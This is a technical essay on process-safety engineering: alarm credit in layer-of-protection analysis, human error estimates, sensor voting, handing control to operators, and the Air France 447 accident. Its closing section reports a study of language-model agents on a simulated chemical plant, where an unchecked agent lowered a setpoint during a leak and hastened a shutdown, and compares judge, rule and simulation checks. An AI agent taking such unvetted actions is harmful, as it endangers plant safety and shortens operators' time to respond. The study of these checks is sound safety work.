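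After the Buncefield explosion, a task group proposed using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for fuel-tank overfill protection, as Chambers and Pearson (2011) recount in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. When the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed British companies' early studies, it found human error probabilities that were too optimistic and teams that counted the benefit of the same person's work twice. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) lists both among some twenty common errors.

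Double counting matters because the multiplication is valid only for independent layers. If the vessel's alarm and trip shared a transmitter, and that transmitter caused all of the trip's failures, both layers would fail in 1 percent of blockages, so the vessel would overflow once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

Human errors also start accidents. In the Leadership Group's example, an operator does a task once a week and makes a particular error with a probability of 0.01 each time, which gives 52 × 0.01, or about one initiating event every two years. In a simple analysis, the same operator then gets no credit for responding to the alarm, because whatever caused the error, such as fatigue or a wrong instruction, may still be present when the alarm sounds.

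### The usual credit of 0.1

HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. It accepts that 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued checks on all three. These figures are design conventions, and the probability of failure could easily be higher than both in a plant with poor alarms.

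For an alarm that does not meet the safety-system standard IEC 61511, the Leadership Group allows a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 at best for the whole chain of sensor, alarm display, operator and valve, even if one component is more reliable than that. A chain credited with a lower PFD counts as a safety instrumented function and has to meet the standard's requirements for a safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2 from 0.01 down to 0.001.

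| PFD claimed for the alarm response | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| 1 (no credit) | Nothing |
| 0.1 | A highly managed alarm, with its own documentation, training and testing |
| Between 0.1 and 0.01 | A safety instrumented function, including an assessment of human error |
| Below 0.01 | An automatic function instead |

British guidance is slightly inconsistent about the last row. HSE cites the alarm guide EEMUA 191 as covering safety-related alarms at SIL 1 or 2, while the Leadership Group cites the same guide for the view that no function involving an operator can be credited with SIL 2. The difference has little practical effect, since HSE's own best figure for an operator is 0.01.

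The international limits have been stable for several years. IEC (2026) still includes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, with its 2017 amendment, in the set of standards it sells. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that this edition calls for a human reliability analysis whenever a plant credits an operator action with reducing risk by more than a factor of 10. The edition also lets a plant count at most two protection layers in its ordinary control system, or only one if a failure of that system starts the accident. The layers must be separate enough to justify this credit. A backup controller that runs alongside the main one does not qualify, because one cause could disable both.

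ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, published in late 2025, is the first standard to cover the upkeep of instrumented protection layers credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 or less. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, the standard covers changes, bypasses, testing and documentation, and companies adopt it voluntarily. ISA covers alarm management in a separate standard, so a plant that credits an operator's response has to consult both.

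*LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) notes that some companies give operators no credit at all, partly because human error rates are hard to measure. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) disagrees, arguing that instruments fail too and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. This is a fair argument for keeping an operator involved when there is time to investigate, but it is much weaker when the operator has only minutes and the same few readings as the software.

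### What has to be in place

The alarm must not depend on whatever has already failed. In the example vessel, this rule gives a different answer for each initiating event.

| What starts the accident | Proposed response | Credit in a simple analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A drifts low | High-level alarm on A | None, because the alarm uses the faulty reading |
| A drifts low | Alarm on a separate sensor, operator shuts the inlet | Up to 10 |
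| The outlet blocks | High-level alarm on A, operator shuts the inlet | Up to 10 |
| The inlet valve sticks open | Any alarm, operator shuts the same valve | None |
| An operator leaves the outlet shut | Any alarm, same operator responds | None |

The operator also needs a clear, high-priority alarm and a written response to follow. HSE wants that response to be simple, obvious and the same every time. The Leadership Group advises caution about giving any credit for the response if the operator would have to consult a supervisor before deciding. Someone must always be present, and the alarm must remain noticeable among the others, but a flood of alarms can hide it.

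Bridges recommends a short trouble-shooting guide for each credited alarm. It starts with any immediate action, then helps the operator decide whether the alarm is real, find the cause and fix or bypass it. For the vessel, the immediate action could be to cut the inflow. That loses some production if the alarm is false, but it keeps the vessel from filling further while somebody measures the level. Because operators may not have time to read the guide during an emergency, Bridges wants them to practise the response until it is second nature, perhaps by drilling each alarm once a year.

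Drills can also test the 0.1 figure. If the drills are independent and realistic, 29 successes in 29 drills show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1. With 20 operators each doing one drill a year, that takes about a year and a half. Showing a probability below 0.01 would take 299 successes in a row, or 15 years. Operators in a drill also expect something to happen. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, adds that it is difficult to establish whether operators maintain the reliability originally estimated for them.

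Anomaly monitors get little credit under these rules. Some tank systems already warn of a stuck gauge or an unexpected change in level, and the Leadership Group calls them useful aids but does not accept them as a protection layer. Companies do not design or manage these monitors to IEC 61511, and the alerts usually go to the same operator who has to stop the transfer. At most, the monitors can support a better estimate of how reliably that operator controls the filling. But an operator who comes to rely on the software may stop checking the level, so adding a monitor does not automatically justify a lower error probability.

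A second person's check has a similar weakness. If the operator tells a colleague which valve to check, the colleague may confirm that the wrong valve is shut. The Leadership Group accepts credit for a check only when it is a formal, recorded requirement and there is good reason to think the checker would notice what the first person missed. A colleague who dips the vessel meets the second condition, but one who looks at A on the same screen does not.

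### The time budget

The process safety time starts when the failure occurs, not when the alarm sounds. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls it one of the most confusing things in IEC 61511. The operator has only the time left after the monitor detects the fault, and must finish acting early enough for the process to react.

In the example vessel, the level rises from 60 percent to overflowing in 20 minutes after the outlet blocks. Suppose the monitor takes 4 minutes to detect the problem, the operator takes 10 to diagnose it and act, and the level takes 3 to stop rising:

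20 − 4 − 10 − 3 = 3 minutes to spare

Small changes in the situation make the sum negative.

| Situation | Time to overflow | Detect | Diagnose and act | Process reacts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet blocks at a level of 60% | 20 min | 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Someone must walk to a manual valve | 20 min | 4 | 15 | 3 | −2 |
| Outlet blocks at a level of 75% | 12.5 min | 4 | 10 | 3 | −4.5 |
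| Inflow is twice as high | 10 min | 2 | 10 | 3 | −5 |

A remotely operated valve would make a human response workable in the second case. In the third, the operator would still be half a minute short even with instant detection, so a better monitor would not be enough. The last two cases need a trip, however good the alarm is.

The three spare minutes are a smaller margin than they appear, because response times vary. Suppose the median is 10 minutes and about two thirds of responses take between 7 and 15 minutes. The operator has 13 minutes, so by a rough calculation a quarter of responses would come too late. For only one in ten to be late, the median would have to be under 8 minutes. Even then, late responses would use up the whole 0.1 allowed for failure, leaving nothing for a failed sensor, a stuck valve or a wrong diagnosis. The Leadership Group therefore asks teams to consider the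 worst-case time, including that of new operators and of experienced ones who have never seen this alarm.

Bridges' rule of thumb leaves a margin by limiting the time allowed for the response to half the process safety time. That allowance should also exceed 5 minutes for work done entirely from the control room, or 10 minutes if someone has to go into the plant. Half of the vessel's 20 minutes is 10, which is enough for a control-room response but not for a field response, which needs more than 10. Bridges also describes storage spheres where operators have more than an hour to switch tanks after a low-level alarm. He considers that response a possible protection layer if operators act quickly enough, and the hazard study recommended a written guide and yearly practice.

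An engineer can give the operator more time by making the alarm sound earlier. One company in the Leadership Group's examples timed its emergency exercises, then allowed a conservative 10 minutes for the response at every tank. The level in one of its tanks can rise by 2.43 metres an hour, or about 0.4 metres in 10 minutes. That tank's overfill level is 20.4 metres, so the company set the final alarm at 20.0 metres, the one before it at 19.6 and the normal fill level at 19.2. The vessel's level rises by 2 percentage points a minute, and the operator and process together need 13 minutes, so a simple high-level alarm would have to sound by the time the level reaches 74 percent.

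Even with that alarm, the trip would act before the operator's response took effect. The alarm sounds 7 minutes after the outlet blocks, so the response takes effect at 20 minutes, but the trip, set at 90 percent, acts at 15 minutes. The operator is therefore a backup in case the trip fails, and the plant should not assume that the alarm reduces how often the trip acts.

### Where human error probabilities come from

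Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a particular task, instead of assuming it is 0.1. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It breaks a task into steps, gives each step an error probability, adjusts for stress and similar conditions, and accounts for the possibility that one error makes the next more likely.

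The handbook treats diagnosis separately, using a curve that depends on the time available. The curve has a cautious version for initial screening and a nominal version for detailed work.

| Time to diagnose one abnormal event | Failure probability, screening | Failure probability, nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
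| 60 minutes | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

If the vessel's operator needs 2 of the 13 available minutes to carry out the action, 11 remain for diagnosis. The nominal curve then gives a failure probability of about 0.08, which would narrowly support the usual credit, but the screening curve gives about 0.4, which would rule it out. Swain and Guttmann drew the curves mainly from expert judgement, and their uncertainty range for the nominal value at 10 minutes runs from 0.01 to 1. The curves' shape is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

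SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory published with the NRC in 2005, is quicker to use. It starts from a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, among them time, stress, training, procedures and the quality of the displays. For the vessel, barely adequate time multiplies the diagnosis figure by 10, high stress doubles it, and a good symptom-based procedure halves it:

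0.01 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Now suppose the displays mislead the operator, for instance because A reads low, and the procedure is merely ordinary. SPAR-H assigns misleading instruments a factor of 50, and the product becomes 10, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are adverse, the method therefore rescales the result. With N as the starting value and F as the product of the factors,

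probability = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 10 / 10.99 = 0.91

The operator would almost certainly fail, so a response to an anomaly in the instruments themselves can be far less reliable than the standard failure probability of 0.1 implies. That figure applies when the indication is clear.

Simulator evidence supports that concern. In the International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC published between 2009 and 2014, 14 crews of licensed operators handled emergencies in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. In one scenario, a relief valve stuck partly open, and crews had five minutes to close the valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator showed the relief valve as open did so, but none of the seven whose indicator wrongly showed it as closed did. In another scenario, a steam generator tube leaked. 13 of 14 crews isolated the leak in time when the signs were plain, but only 7 of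 14 did when other faults masked them.

The analysts often identified which tasks would be hard, but their probabilities for the same task could differ by a factor of ten or more, and no method was clearly best. In a later study at an American simulator, teams using the same method also reached different answers. Neither study had enough crews to measure a probability as small as 0.01. These methods are better at finding what makes a task difficult than at showing that an operator is reliable enough for SIL 1.

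*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a simpler tool for ordinary alarms. The tool estimates the time an operator needs to decide and act, weighs the conditions that affect performance, and indicates whether a credit of 0.1 is justified. It is not intended to justify two such credits, although it can indicate whether more than one might be possible.

### Minimum times in nuclear plants

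Nuclear regulators have often avoided the uncertainty about quick diagnoses by giving no credit for operator actions in the first minutes of an accident. German practice is to design reactors so that they need no operator action for 30 minutes. European utilities have adopted the same figure for control-room actions in new designs, and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. A 30-minute rule would give no credit for the operator's response on the example vessel.

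The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, first issued in 1984, set longer minimum response times for rarer and more severe events and included an allowance for each manual action. These times were initially based largely on engineering judgement about how long a crew needs to get over the initial confusion, confirm what the automatic systems have done and reach a diagnosis. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran simulator exercises in the early 1980s to provide better evidence for them.

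US policy on digital protection systems moved in the same direction. In 2007 the NRC's interim guidance called for a separate automatic backup wherever operators would have less than 30 minutes to compensate for a software failure. Later guidance lets a company credit faster actions if it compares the time required with the time available and validates the response with crews in a simulator. Small margins receive closer scrutiny.

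A fixed minimum response time is simple to enforce and doesn't depend on an optimistic analysis, but it treats an easy action the same as a confusing one. Demonstrated times are better for a practised response with a single unambiguous cue. An alarm from a learned monitor rarely fits that description, because the operator must first work out whether the process, an instrument or the model is at fault. A generous minimum time makes more sense for these alarms.

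### When the trip's own sensors disagree

A trip must act before anyone can investigate, so its designers decide in advance how it responds when its sensors conflict. Suppose the vessel's trip has a setpoint of 90 percent and two dedicated transmitters, one reading 92 percent and the other 70. Under one-out-of-two voting, a high reading from either transmitter stops the inflow, so the vessel trips. Under two-out-of-two voting, both must read above the setpoint, so the vessel keeps filling. With a third transmitter, two-out-of-three voting stops the inflow when at least two read above the setpoint.

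The choice trades missed trips against needless ones. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, T the interval between tests, s the rate at which one sensor falsely calls for a trip, and R the time taken to repair it. Engineers commonly use these approximations:

| Voting | Chance of failing on demand | Needless trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT / 2 | s |
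| One out of two | (λT)² / 3 | 2s |
| Two out of two | λT | 2s²R |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 6s²R |

The formulas assume that sensors fail independently. A common-mode fault defeats the redundancy, so engineers add a term for it. If a share β of failures affects all the sensors at once, they add βλT/2 to the middle column for the redundant arrangements (one out of two and two out of three) and βs to the last column for the arrangements that need two votes.

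Suppose each transmitter fails dangerously once in 50 years and sends a false trip signal once in 20 years. Suppose also that technicians test the transmitters yearly and take three days to repair one that sends a false signal, and that β is 10 percent.

| Voting | Chance of failing on demand | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 1 in 20 years |
| One out of two | 0.0011 | 1 in 10 years |
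| Two out of two | 0.02 | 1 in 200 years |
| Two out of three | 0.0014 | 1 in 200 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it does well on both measures. Common-mode failures account for 0.001 of its remaining 0.0014 failure probability, so a fourth identical transmitter could remove at most 0.0004. These figures cover only the transmitters. The logic and the shut-off valve add their own failures, and the valve often contributes a large share.

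Two-out-of-two voting makes sense when a needless shutdown is costly and the PFD requirement is modest. In an example from Bridges, the high-level trip on storage spheres needs both sensors to agree and is rated SIL 1.

When technicians find one of three sensors faulty, the plant has to choose how the other two vote. If either can trip the vessel, it stays well protected but is more likely to shut down needlessly. Requiring both to agree avoids needless trips but makes the protection much more likely to fail when it is needed. A few days of requiring agreement make little difference, but three months raise the year's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.0014 to about 0.006, so a plant that chooses this option needs a firm deadline for the repair. If a plant with a one-out-of-two pair loses a sensor, it must either rely on the remaining one, with a PFD of 0.01, or trip immediately.

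Software can be wrong when it declares a sensor faulty. If it disconnected the transmitter reading 92 because the other transmitter and the model both showed a lower level, it might remove the only correct reading. The Leadership Group's guidance allows overrides on a trip's inputs only where the plant can justify them, and none on its outputs. The group also prefers sensors with a continuous reading over simple switches, because the plant can then raise an alarm when the trip sensor's reading differs from the ordinary level gauge's. At Buncefield, such a comparison could have exposed the stuck gauge hours before the tank overflowed.

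### Whether a learned estimate should have a vote

The best argument for letting the estimate M vote is that it can reveal an error the transmitters share, the kind of failure that dominates the PFD of a redundant trip. M also needs no new hole in the vessel. Tripping on a calculated value is not new, since some US reactors have for decades shut down automatically when a computer calculates that the fuel is too close to overheating.

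Those reactor calculations, however, use fixed equations over a range that engineers have checked. A learned model's failures are harder to describe because it may work for years and then fail every time the plant runs a particular feedstock, instead of wearing out at a steady rate λ that a yearly test can reveal. The model is also most likely to be outside its training data during start-ups and upsets, when a trip is most likely to be needed. Showing a PFD below 0.01 would take about 300 realistic, independent demands without a failure, and every refit of the model would put that evidence in doubt.

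M is also not fully independent of the ordinary control system, because it uses that system's flow meters and temperature sensors. If one of those meters gives the controller a false reading, the same fault can cause the high level and keep the trip from detecting it. The plant could install separate meters for M, but they would cost about as much as another kind of level sensor, such as radar, whose failures are much easier to test for.

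The effect of a vote also depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose the model M misses one real high level in ten, independently of the transmitters. This is optimistic, since nobody has tested M on real overfills.

| What can trip the vessel | Chance of failing on demand |
|---|---|
| Both transmitters together | 0.02 |
| Any two of the two transmitters and M | 0.003 |
| Either transmitter | 0.0011 |
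| Either transmitter or M alone | 0.0001 |

Giving M a vote would improve a two-out-of-two trip but weaken a one-out-of-two trip, because one working transmitter could no longer trip the vessel without M. More importantly, M was included to catch errors shared by both transmitters, and in that case two-out-of-three voting would always outvote it. M could catch such an error only if it could trip the vessel alone. If M falsely showed a high level twice a year, the vessel would then have two needless trips a year instead of one in ten years.

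Standards so far offer little support for such a vote. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard behind IEC 61511, recommends against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that can make a safety decision automatically from AI that only supports diagnosis within a safety system. It also recognises that existing safety standards are not sufficient for some AI techniques. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a plant cannot certify a voting model against it.

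A new edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC says the draft of the first part clarifies how the scope applies to human factors and to artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology. A clearer scope would help engineers know which rules apply, but they would still have to show how often a particular model fails.

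For now, the most defensible use of M is to compare it with the trip's transmitters and raise an alarm when they differ. The monitor should get the trip's data through a read-only link. The comparison can expose a drift shared by the transmitters days before the trip is needed, when an operator has time to have the level measured by hand. The plant should claim no risk reduction for this comparison, and M should never be able to delay or veto a trip.

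## Handing over control as well as information

The software usually hands over control because it has rejected a reading that the controller needs. The handover and the alarm can come at different times. A monitor can raise an alarm without changing how the loop is controlled, and a loop that has lost its reading can sometimes run safely for hours before anyone has to adjust the valve.

### What a loop can do without its reading

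Suppose the monitor declares transmitter A bad in the example vessel. The level controller then has four options.

| Fallback | What the outlet valve does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | Stays where it is | Nothing corrects a change in the inflow |
| Switch to B or M | Keeps responding to the level | The new source may also be wrong |
| Go to manual | Moves when the operator moves it | The operator may not be ready |
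| Go to a safe position | Moves to a preset position, usually with the inlet shut | Stops production |

Holding the output works better than it sounds. In normal operation, liquid enters the vessel at 2 points of level a minute and leaves at the same rate. If the outlet valve freezes and the inflow then rises by 5 percent, the level climbs by 0.1 points a minute and takes five hours to get from 60 percent to the trip at 90. With a 25 percent rise it takes one hour. (These figures are illustrative, as before.)

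Those times assume the valve froze in a sensible position. If A fails by dropping suddenly, the controller starts to close the outlet before the monitor has rejected the reading. If the valve passes only half the normal flow by then, holding it there makes the level rise by 1 point a minute, and the vessel trips in 30 minutes. The software should therefore return the valve to its position before the fault. With slow drift, the outflow still matches the inflow, so the valve position is about right, but the level is wrong and freezing the valve keeps it wrong.

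Switching sensors can jolt the process. If A reads 62 and B reads 55, the change moves the controller's input by 7 points, and a controller that moves the valve 2 percentage points per point of level would close it by 14 at once. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which resets the controller's memory of past errors so that the output starts where it was. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, a simulated chemical plant for testing AI agents, use this form of it when a loop returns from manual to automatic control:

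output = b + K × (setpoint − reading) + I

I = present output − b − K × (setpoint − new reading)

Here b is the normal output, K is the gain and I is the accumulated correction. If b is 50, K is −2, the current output is 45, the setpoint is 60 and B reads 55, then I is 45 − 50 + 10, or 5. The new output is 50 − 10 + 5 = 45, so the valve does not jump. It then moves gradually until B reaches the setpoint. Because the switch is barely visible on the trend display, the software should also send a notice of it.

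The right safe position is not always obvious. For the vessel, it is a closed inlet. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated reactor, the reaction absorbs heat, so the protection system responds to high pressure by stopping the heating and opening the vents, but it leaves the feed running. It cuts the feed to 40 percent only at a higher pressure. A command to move to a safe position also doesn't work on a valve that has failed. If a fault limits the vent to 20 percent of its opening, a command to open it further has no effect.

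For the vessel, the control system could reasonably switch to B if B and M agree, hold the valve if they do not, and close the inlet if nobody has established the true level by a deadline. An operator could then choose whether to take manual control before that deadline.

### What the operator needs at that moment

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French investigation into the loss of Air France flight 447, lists the conditions under which a crew is likely to respond well to a failure. The signal has to be strong enough to interrupt their current task, and they have to believe it. They need to be able to identify the type of failure quickly. They should have rehearsed the first actions until these are automatic, and nothing else on display should suggest a different response.

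In the vessel, an alarm that reads "level control in manual" would fail most of these tests. A better one would show that the software rejected A because it disagrees with both B and M, that the outlet valve is holding at 45 percent, and that the level is probably near 55. It would also give the first action, a hand measurement, and the time at which the inlet will close if nobody takes over. Listing the other loops that depend on A also helps, since the operator may otherwise assume they are still working normally.

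### Bainbridge's argument

All this assumes that the operator can take over. Bainbridge questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about process plants. The argument has six premises.

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.
2. Manual skill fades without practice, especially the feel for how far and how fast to move a control. An operator who was once experienced may set the process oscillating.
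3. Knowledge of how the plant behaves develops through use, and people recall it less easily when they rarely need it.
4. A picture of what the plant is doing now takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.
5. Nobody can watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour.
6. Something is usually wrong when a takeover is needed, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

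Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. This follows fairly well from the premises, but some of them are stronger than others.

Experiments published in 1950 found the limit on attention. This limit is a good reason not to rely on people to spot anomalies, and Bainbridge proposed an automatic alarm instead. It is then unclear who would notice if the alarm system stopped working.

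The time an operator needs to understand the situation is a more serious problem. The example vessel can overflow in 20 minutes, so an operator who has been busy elsewhere may have to act before fully understanding what is happening.

The evidence on fading skill is mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If process operators are similar, many could still set a valve by hand but would struggle to decide which reading to believe, which is usually the harder task when a sensor disagreement causes the handover.

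Bainbridge also recognised that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. The problem is therefore worst in plants with the most successful automation, which may need to spend the most on training. Written procedures only partly help, because they cannot cover every case and the operator has to fill the gaps. Engineers use procedures, training and automation to reduce variation in how people work, but *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of these measures would work without people's ability to adapt.

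### Experiments on taking over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Automation reduced people's awareness of the situation, and those with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of control people had kept made a large difference. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working out answers to passively receiving them.

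Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened performance after it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. This fairly directly supports treating information and control separately. On these results, software that chooses the response is riskier than a monitor that estimates the level and leaves the response to the operator.

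The older experiments that Bainbridge reviews had more mixed results. In one, people did better by hand when controlling a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Automation therefore seems to help most when the workload is high. Laboratory sessions are also short, so they measure lost attention better than skills lost over years.

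### Making a takeover easier

A controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements as well. Suppose the vessel's outlet slowly clogs, and the controller has to open the valve another 5 percentage points every hour to keep the level steady. If the valve starts at 45 percent, it is fully open after 11 hours, and the level begins to rise only then. An alarm set at a valve position of 70 percent would sound after 5 hours, leaving 6 hours to clear the outlet, but it would not give this early warning of a sudden blockage.

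Control can be shared, with the software keeping the fast part of the task and the operator taking the slow part. If both transmitters fail, for example, the controller could keep the outflow equal to the metered inflow while the operator corrects the level every hour from a hand measurement. This works only if the operator knows exactly what the software is still doing. Bainbridge compares working without that knowledge to working in a team that hasn't agreed who is responsible for what.

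To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggests hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. The first idea has some experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, found that people who briefly took a task back from the automation were better at noticing its failures afterwards. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

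A fallback can make the handover gradual, giving the operator time to understand the state of the plant. With the vessel's valve held near its normal position, even a 25 percent rise in the inflow leaves an hour before the trip, which is longer than the 15 to 30 minutes in Bainbridge's fourth premise. The software can hold the valve, show the evidence, and release control only when the operator confirms. A blocked outlet leaves no time for this, so the plant needs either a trip or a response that the operator has practised until it is automatic, such as cutting the inflow. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

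### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected, followed within seconds by the automatic thrust control. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

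The aircraft's logic was much like a plant's. Its flight control computers normally use the median of three airspeeds. If one strays too far, they reject it and average the other two. If those two disagree, the computers reject them as well and switch to a reduced form of control, without the usual protection against stalling. The engines held their last thrust, and the pilots had to fly manually. The automatic control had just throttled back to slow the aircraft, so the engines were held at 84 percent of their rated fan speed when level flight needed 95 percent.

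The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The original fault was nearly over when the warning began. The airspeed was wrong on the left display for 29 seconds and on the right for at most 61. BEA's simulation indicates that if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude.

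The displays made diagnosis harder in three ways.

- The computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but no message reported it. The crew got a list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and one line giving a maximum speed, which may have suggested that they were flying too fast.
- The bars that guide the pilot's steering vanished and came back several times. When they returned, they were at times calling for a climb.
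- The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle of the airflow as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument in several respects. Neither co-pilot had trained for manual flying or unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out in the time left what had happened.

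The accident shows that a handover can fail badly when the crew is unpractised and the displays obscure the cause, but it does not show how much each of these contributed. BEA also studied 13 similar incidents on the same family of aircraft. The autopilot disconnected in all of them and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, although BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the official procedure. Most crews held a cruising attitude or descended a little. Takeovers therefore usually worked, at least when the crew did very little. But even if the incidents were a fair sample, 13 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure probability of up to about 20 percent.

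Some of this applies directly to a plant:

- When software rejects a reading, the alarm should give the rejection as the cause, ahead of everything that follows from it.
- Automation that has withdrawn should not resume giving advice without a clear announcement.
- An alarm should not clear because its input has become implausible. If the vessel's software discards any level above 100 percent as impossible, the high-level alarm could fall silent just as the vessel overflows.
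- Training should include the flood of secondary alarms that a real failure produces. The crew had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but in an exercise without the failure messages.

The main difference is that most plants can trip to a safe state, while an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The crew also had less than a minute before the stall warning, while the vessel's operator has up to 20 minutes. The valve can therefore be held for a while as the operator thinks, and the plant can trip if that takes too long. However, the pilots had only one aircraft to look after and were already at its controls, while a plant operator may be looking after dozens of loops and may not have looked at this one all day.

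### Software that tries to recover first

Software could also attempt a repair before anyone takes over. Vyas and Mercangöz, of Imperial College London, tested this with language-model agents on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent protective interlocks.

The agents work above these layers. An agent may change a setpoint or the production rate, start a standby pump, or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It cannot bypass an interlock. A monitor based on principal component analysis detects the fault, another step ranks possible causes, and the language model proposes up to three commands. The researchers compared five ways to vet a proposal:

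- no check beyond whether the plant can execute the command;
- a judge, which is a second call to the same language model;
- a 30-minute simulation of the proposal on an exact copy of the plant;
- fixed rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure;
- the fixed rules plus a 30-minute simulation.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops when the agent made one decision per new event.

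| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For the first three models, checked agents cut the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. But unchecked agents had only 7 stops, so nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance, including the rise from 13 to 15 when Llama, the smallest model, had a judge.

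Llama's fall from 13 to 7 under the rules is large enough to take seriously, but the rules may not have worked by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The researchers suggest that the form the model had to complete and the feedback on rejected attempts may have steered it towards a usable command.

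Checks mattered more when the agent could act again every five minutes, because it had more chances to do harm. With GPT-5 nano, the plant stopped 9 times without checks, 11 times with the judge, and 5 times with either the rules or the simulation. In one run, the drum that collects condensed product was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run instead of 46. Since the leak had begun at 10 minutes, the agent cut the time anyone else had to respond from 36 minutes to 13.

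The comparison with no agent also favors the agent. In eight of the 18 scenarios that ended in a stop, the main remedy was to start a standby pump. A simple interlock can do that without a language model, but the study has no such baseline. A fairer test would measure how many stops an agent prevents after engineers have automated the obvious responses.

The models were small, and much larger ones were available by then, so the error rates are weak evidence of what the best agents could do. The plant was simulated, and the simulation check used a perfect copy of it, which no real plant has. The researchers also paused the plant's clock while the agents worked. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to almost 7 minutes, and after one of the pump failures the plant stopped within 7 minutes, so a slow agent that prevented that stop in the simulation would have acted too late in a real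 plant.

### When an agent should stop and call a person

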